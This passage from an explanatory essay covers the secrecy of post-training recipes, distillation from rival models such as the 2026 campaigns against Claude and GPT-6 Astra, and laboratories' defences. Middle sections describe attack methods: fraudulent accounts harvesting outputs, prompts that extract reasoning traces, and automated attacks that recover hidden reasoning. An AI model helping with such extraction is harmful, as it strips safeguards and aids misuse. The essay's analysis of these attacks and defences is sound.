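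Evaluation was another obstacle, because a team that can't measure improvement reliably can't tune DPO or PPO well. Meta could test its model on its own users as well as on the public Chatbot Arena, while most academic teams relied on GPT-4 as a judge. Lambert concluded that nobody should trust AlpacaEval blindly after his long-winded PPO models scored high on it.

In May 2024, a year after the DPO paper, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman whether better post-training would give a company a moat, a lead that rivals can't easily close. Schulman, then at OpenAI, was the lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced PPO. He called it "something of a moat" because the operation is complex and takes many skilled people. "There's a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge that's required," he said. OpenAI had an interest in rivals believing this, but Schulman also said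 that others could build up similar efforts, and he gave concrete examples of what the work involved. OpenAI hired different groups of people to label writing and technical subjects, and sometimes needed experts. A company that uses DPO still has to learn whom to hire for which task.

### Training on a rival's answers

Schulman also said the moat is weaker because a company can train on the outputs of someone else's model, or have that model judge its own model's answers. He expected that smaller companies were already doing this to get started, and said that it "catches you up to a large extent". It could also happen by accident, when a hired annotator pastes the task into a chatbot and copies out the reply.

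This is distillation, and it makes the recipe partly unnecessary. The rival's model has already been through RLHF, so its answers reflect that training, including preferences that nobody wrote down. A copier can use those answers for supervised fine-tuning without knowing whether the rival used PPO or DPO. When the rival's model acts as a judge, it replaces the annotators or the reward model. However, *Zephyr* cites earlier work which found that distilled models don't match the performance of their teachers.

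Zephyr and Tülu 2 both depended on GPT-4's judgements for most of their preference data and on OpenAI's models for much of their fine-tuning data. OpenAI's terms forbid customers, with some exceptions, to use its outputs to develop competing models. By early 2025, Lambert called distilling from strong models a fundamental part of successful post-training and said that researchers worried less about the terms of service.

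In 2026, American laboratories objected to competitors' use of their models. In February, OpenAI sent a memo to a congressional committee accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its work, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which it named three Chinese companies and reported more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

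| Company | Exchanges | Some of the capabilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, coordination of tools |

Anthropic says the grading requests made Claude work as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Other prompts from DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would produce training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* notes that OpenAI had reported attempts to recreate a whole training pipeline.

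In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six companies of distilling American models and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 only for later versions.

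The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they contributed to the finished model. DeepSeek's 150,000 are fewer than the 256,000 answers that GPT-4 scored for UltraFeedback, the public dataset behind Zephyr. DeepSeek's exchanges could still train a preference stage, but its published work on GRPO shows that it also had a method of its own. MiniMax's 13 million are harder to dismiss as a small contribution. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Sources in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model designs, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian report on a Reuters investigation.

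Copying a model may take little data, according to the same investigation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used GPT-4o mini to translate and process them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on those examples. They published the method, which did not require them to know how OpenAI had trained o1.

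In October 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the claim comes largely from anonymous sources, and nobody has published server logs or training data to confirm it.

### What a laboratory can still keep secret

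DPO's central idea is that the policy's probabilities, compared with the reference model's, can stand in for a reward model. An engineer can remember this after a single meeting, and someone who knows the field can code it in a day and test it on one machine. Academics at Stanford published the idea, so nobody had to leak it. If a company had found it first and kept it secret, someone else would probably have found it before long, because the formula for the best policy had been in print since 2007 and SLiC-HF had come close to the same idea.

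A working PPO pipeline with a thousand settings is harder to steal. No one can memorise them all, and a copied list is much less useful for a different model because settings such as the KL coefficient depend on the reward model. A thief would also want the code, the reward model and the data, and copying those leaves traces.

A secret that is quick to explain can still last for a while if outsiders don't know where to look. DeepSeek, for example, kept R1's clip limit unpublished for a year. The valuable secret was which of the many settings mattered, and someone could have revealed that in a single conversation.

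Large collections are easier to protect, including human preference data, customers' prompts, training code and the logs of failed runs. The logs may be the most underrated. A competitor who read the full record of Meta's PPO runs, for instance, could skip the experiments that failed.

The people who ran the experiments can leave, however. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to a start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, within a year. Lambert worked at Hugging Face before he joined the Allen Institute for AI. California, home to most of the American laboratories, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Companies there can sue over trade secrets, as xAI did in August 2025, when it accused a former engineer of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. Such a case is much easier to bring over files than over what someone remembers.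 Trade-secret law also doesn't stop a competitor from working out the same idea independently.

It is unclear how far the law restricts distillation. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that calling it "theft" is inaccurate because a distiller never gets the model's weights or source code. It also argues that copyright doesn't cover distillation. That leaves the terms of service, which are hard to enforce against a company in another country that uses false accounts. Laboratories have therefore relied on technical defences. The agencies' advisory recommends detecting suspicious accounts, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

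Companies also hide their models' reasoning, because the steps can contain information that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers try to recover that hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the updated GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Both companies measured their own defences, and a distiller who escapes detection isn't counted. According to IBTimes UK's sources, Anthropic's restrictions pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI.

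The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) lists distillation, industrial espionage and better access to computing power as ways for Chinese laboratories to catch up. Of the three, only espionage would depend much on how long a laboratory's training recipe is. Distillation uses a model's answers, which a company selling access has to show customers however well it guards its training method.

### Gains and risks for safety research

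Preference training that takes less computing helped people outside the companies study what it does to a model. Razin and colleagues could test how DPO weakened a model's refusals because they could run the training themselves, change the data and run it again. The *Tulu 3* team released versions of the model from after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, along with training data and code. Researchers can compare these versions to find the stage at which a behaviour appeared. PPO would have allowed the same studies in principle, but with more computing and more doubt about whether an odd result came from a bug.

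The lessons apply only partly to commercial models, because outsiders don't know how closed laboratories train them. Studying DPO teaches little about how a policy exploits a reward model or an answer-checking program, since DPO uses neither. Open versions of PPO and GRPO are more useful for learning about this than a simpler loss.

Anyone can also run DPO without caring about safety. The Zephyr team said they considered only helpfulness. On ToxiGen, which measures how often a model writes toxic text, Zephyr scored 64.0%. Ivison and colleagues, who used the same preference dataset, reported that the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model scored 7.0% before DPO and 0.5% after it. The base models and fine-tuning data differed, so the loss function evidently doesn't determine how safe a model is.

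Laboratories make a similar point about distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that copying a model's capabilities without its safety measures increases the risk of misuse. OpenAI adds that a model trained on harmless coding answers may also pick up skills useful for attacks. These companies have a commercial reason to object to distillation, but the ToxiGen scores show that a small team can produce a capable model with few safeguards, even by accident. Keeping DPO secret would have done little to prevent this, since Zephyr was already a fairly capable chatbot before the DPO stage.
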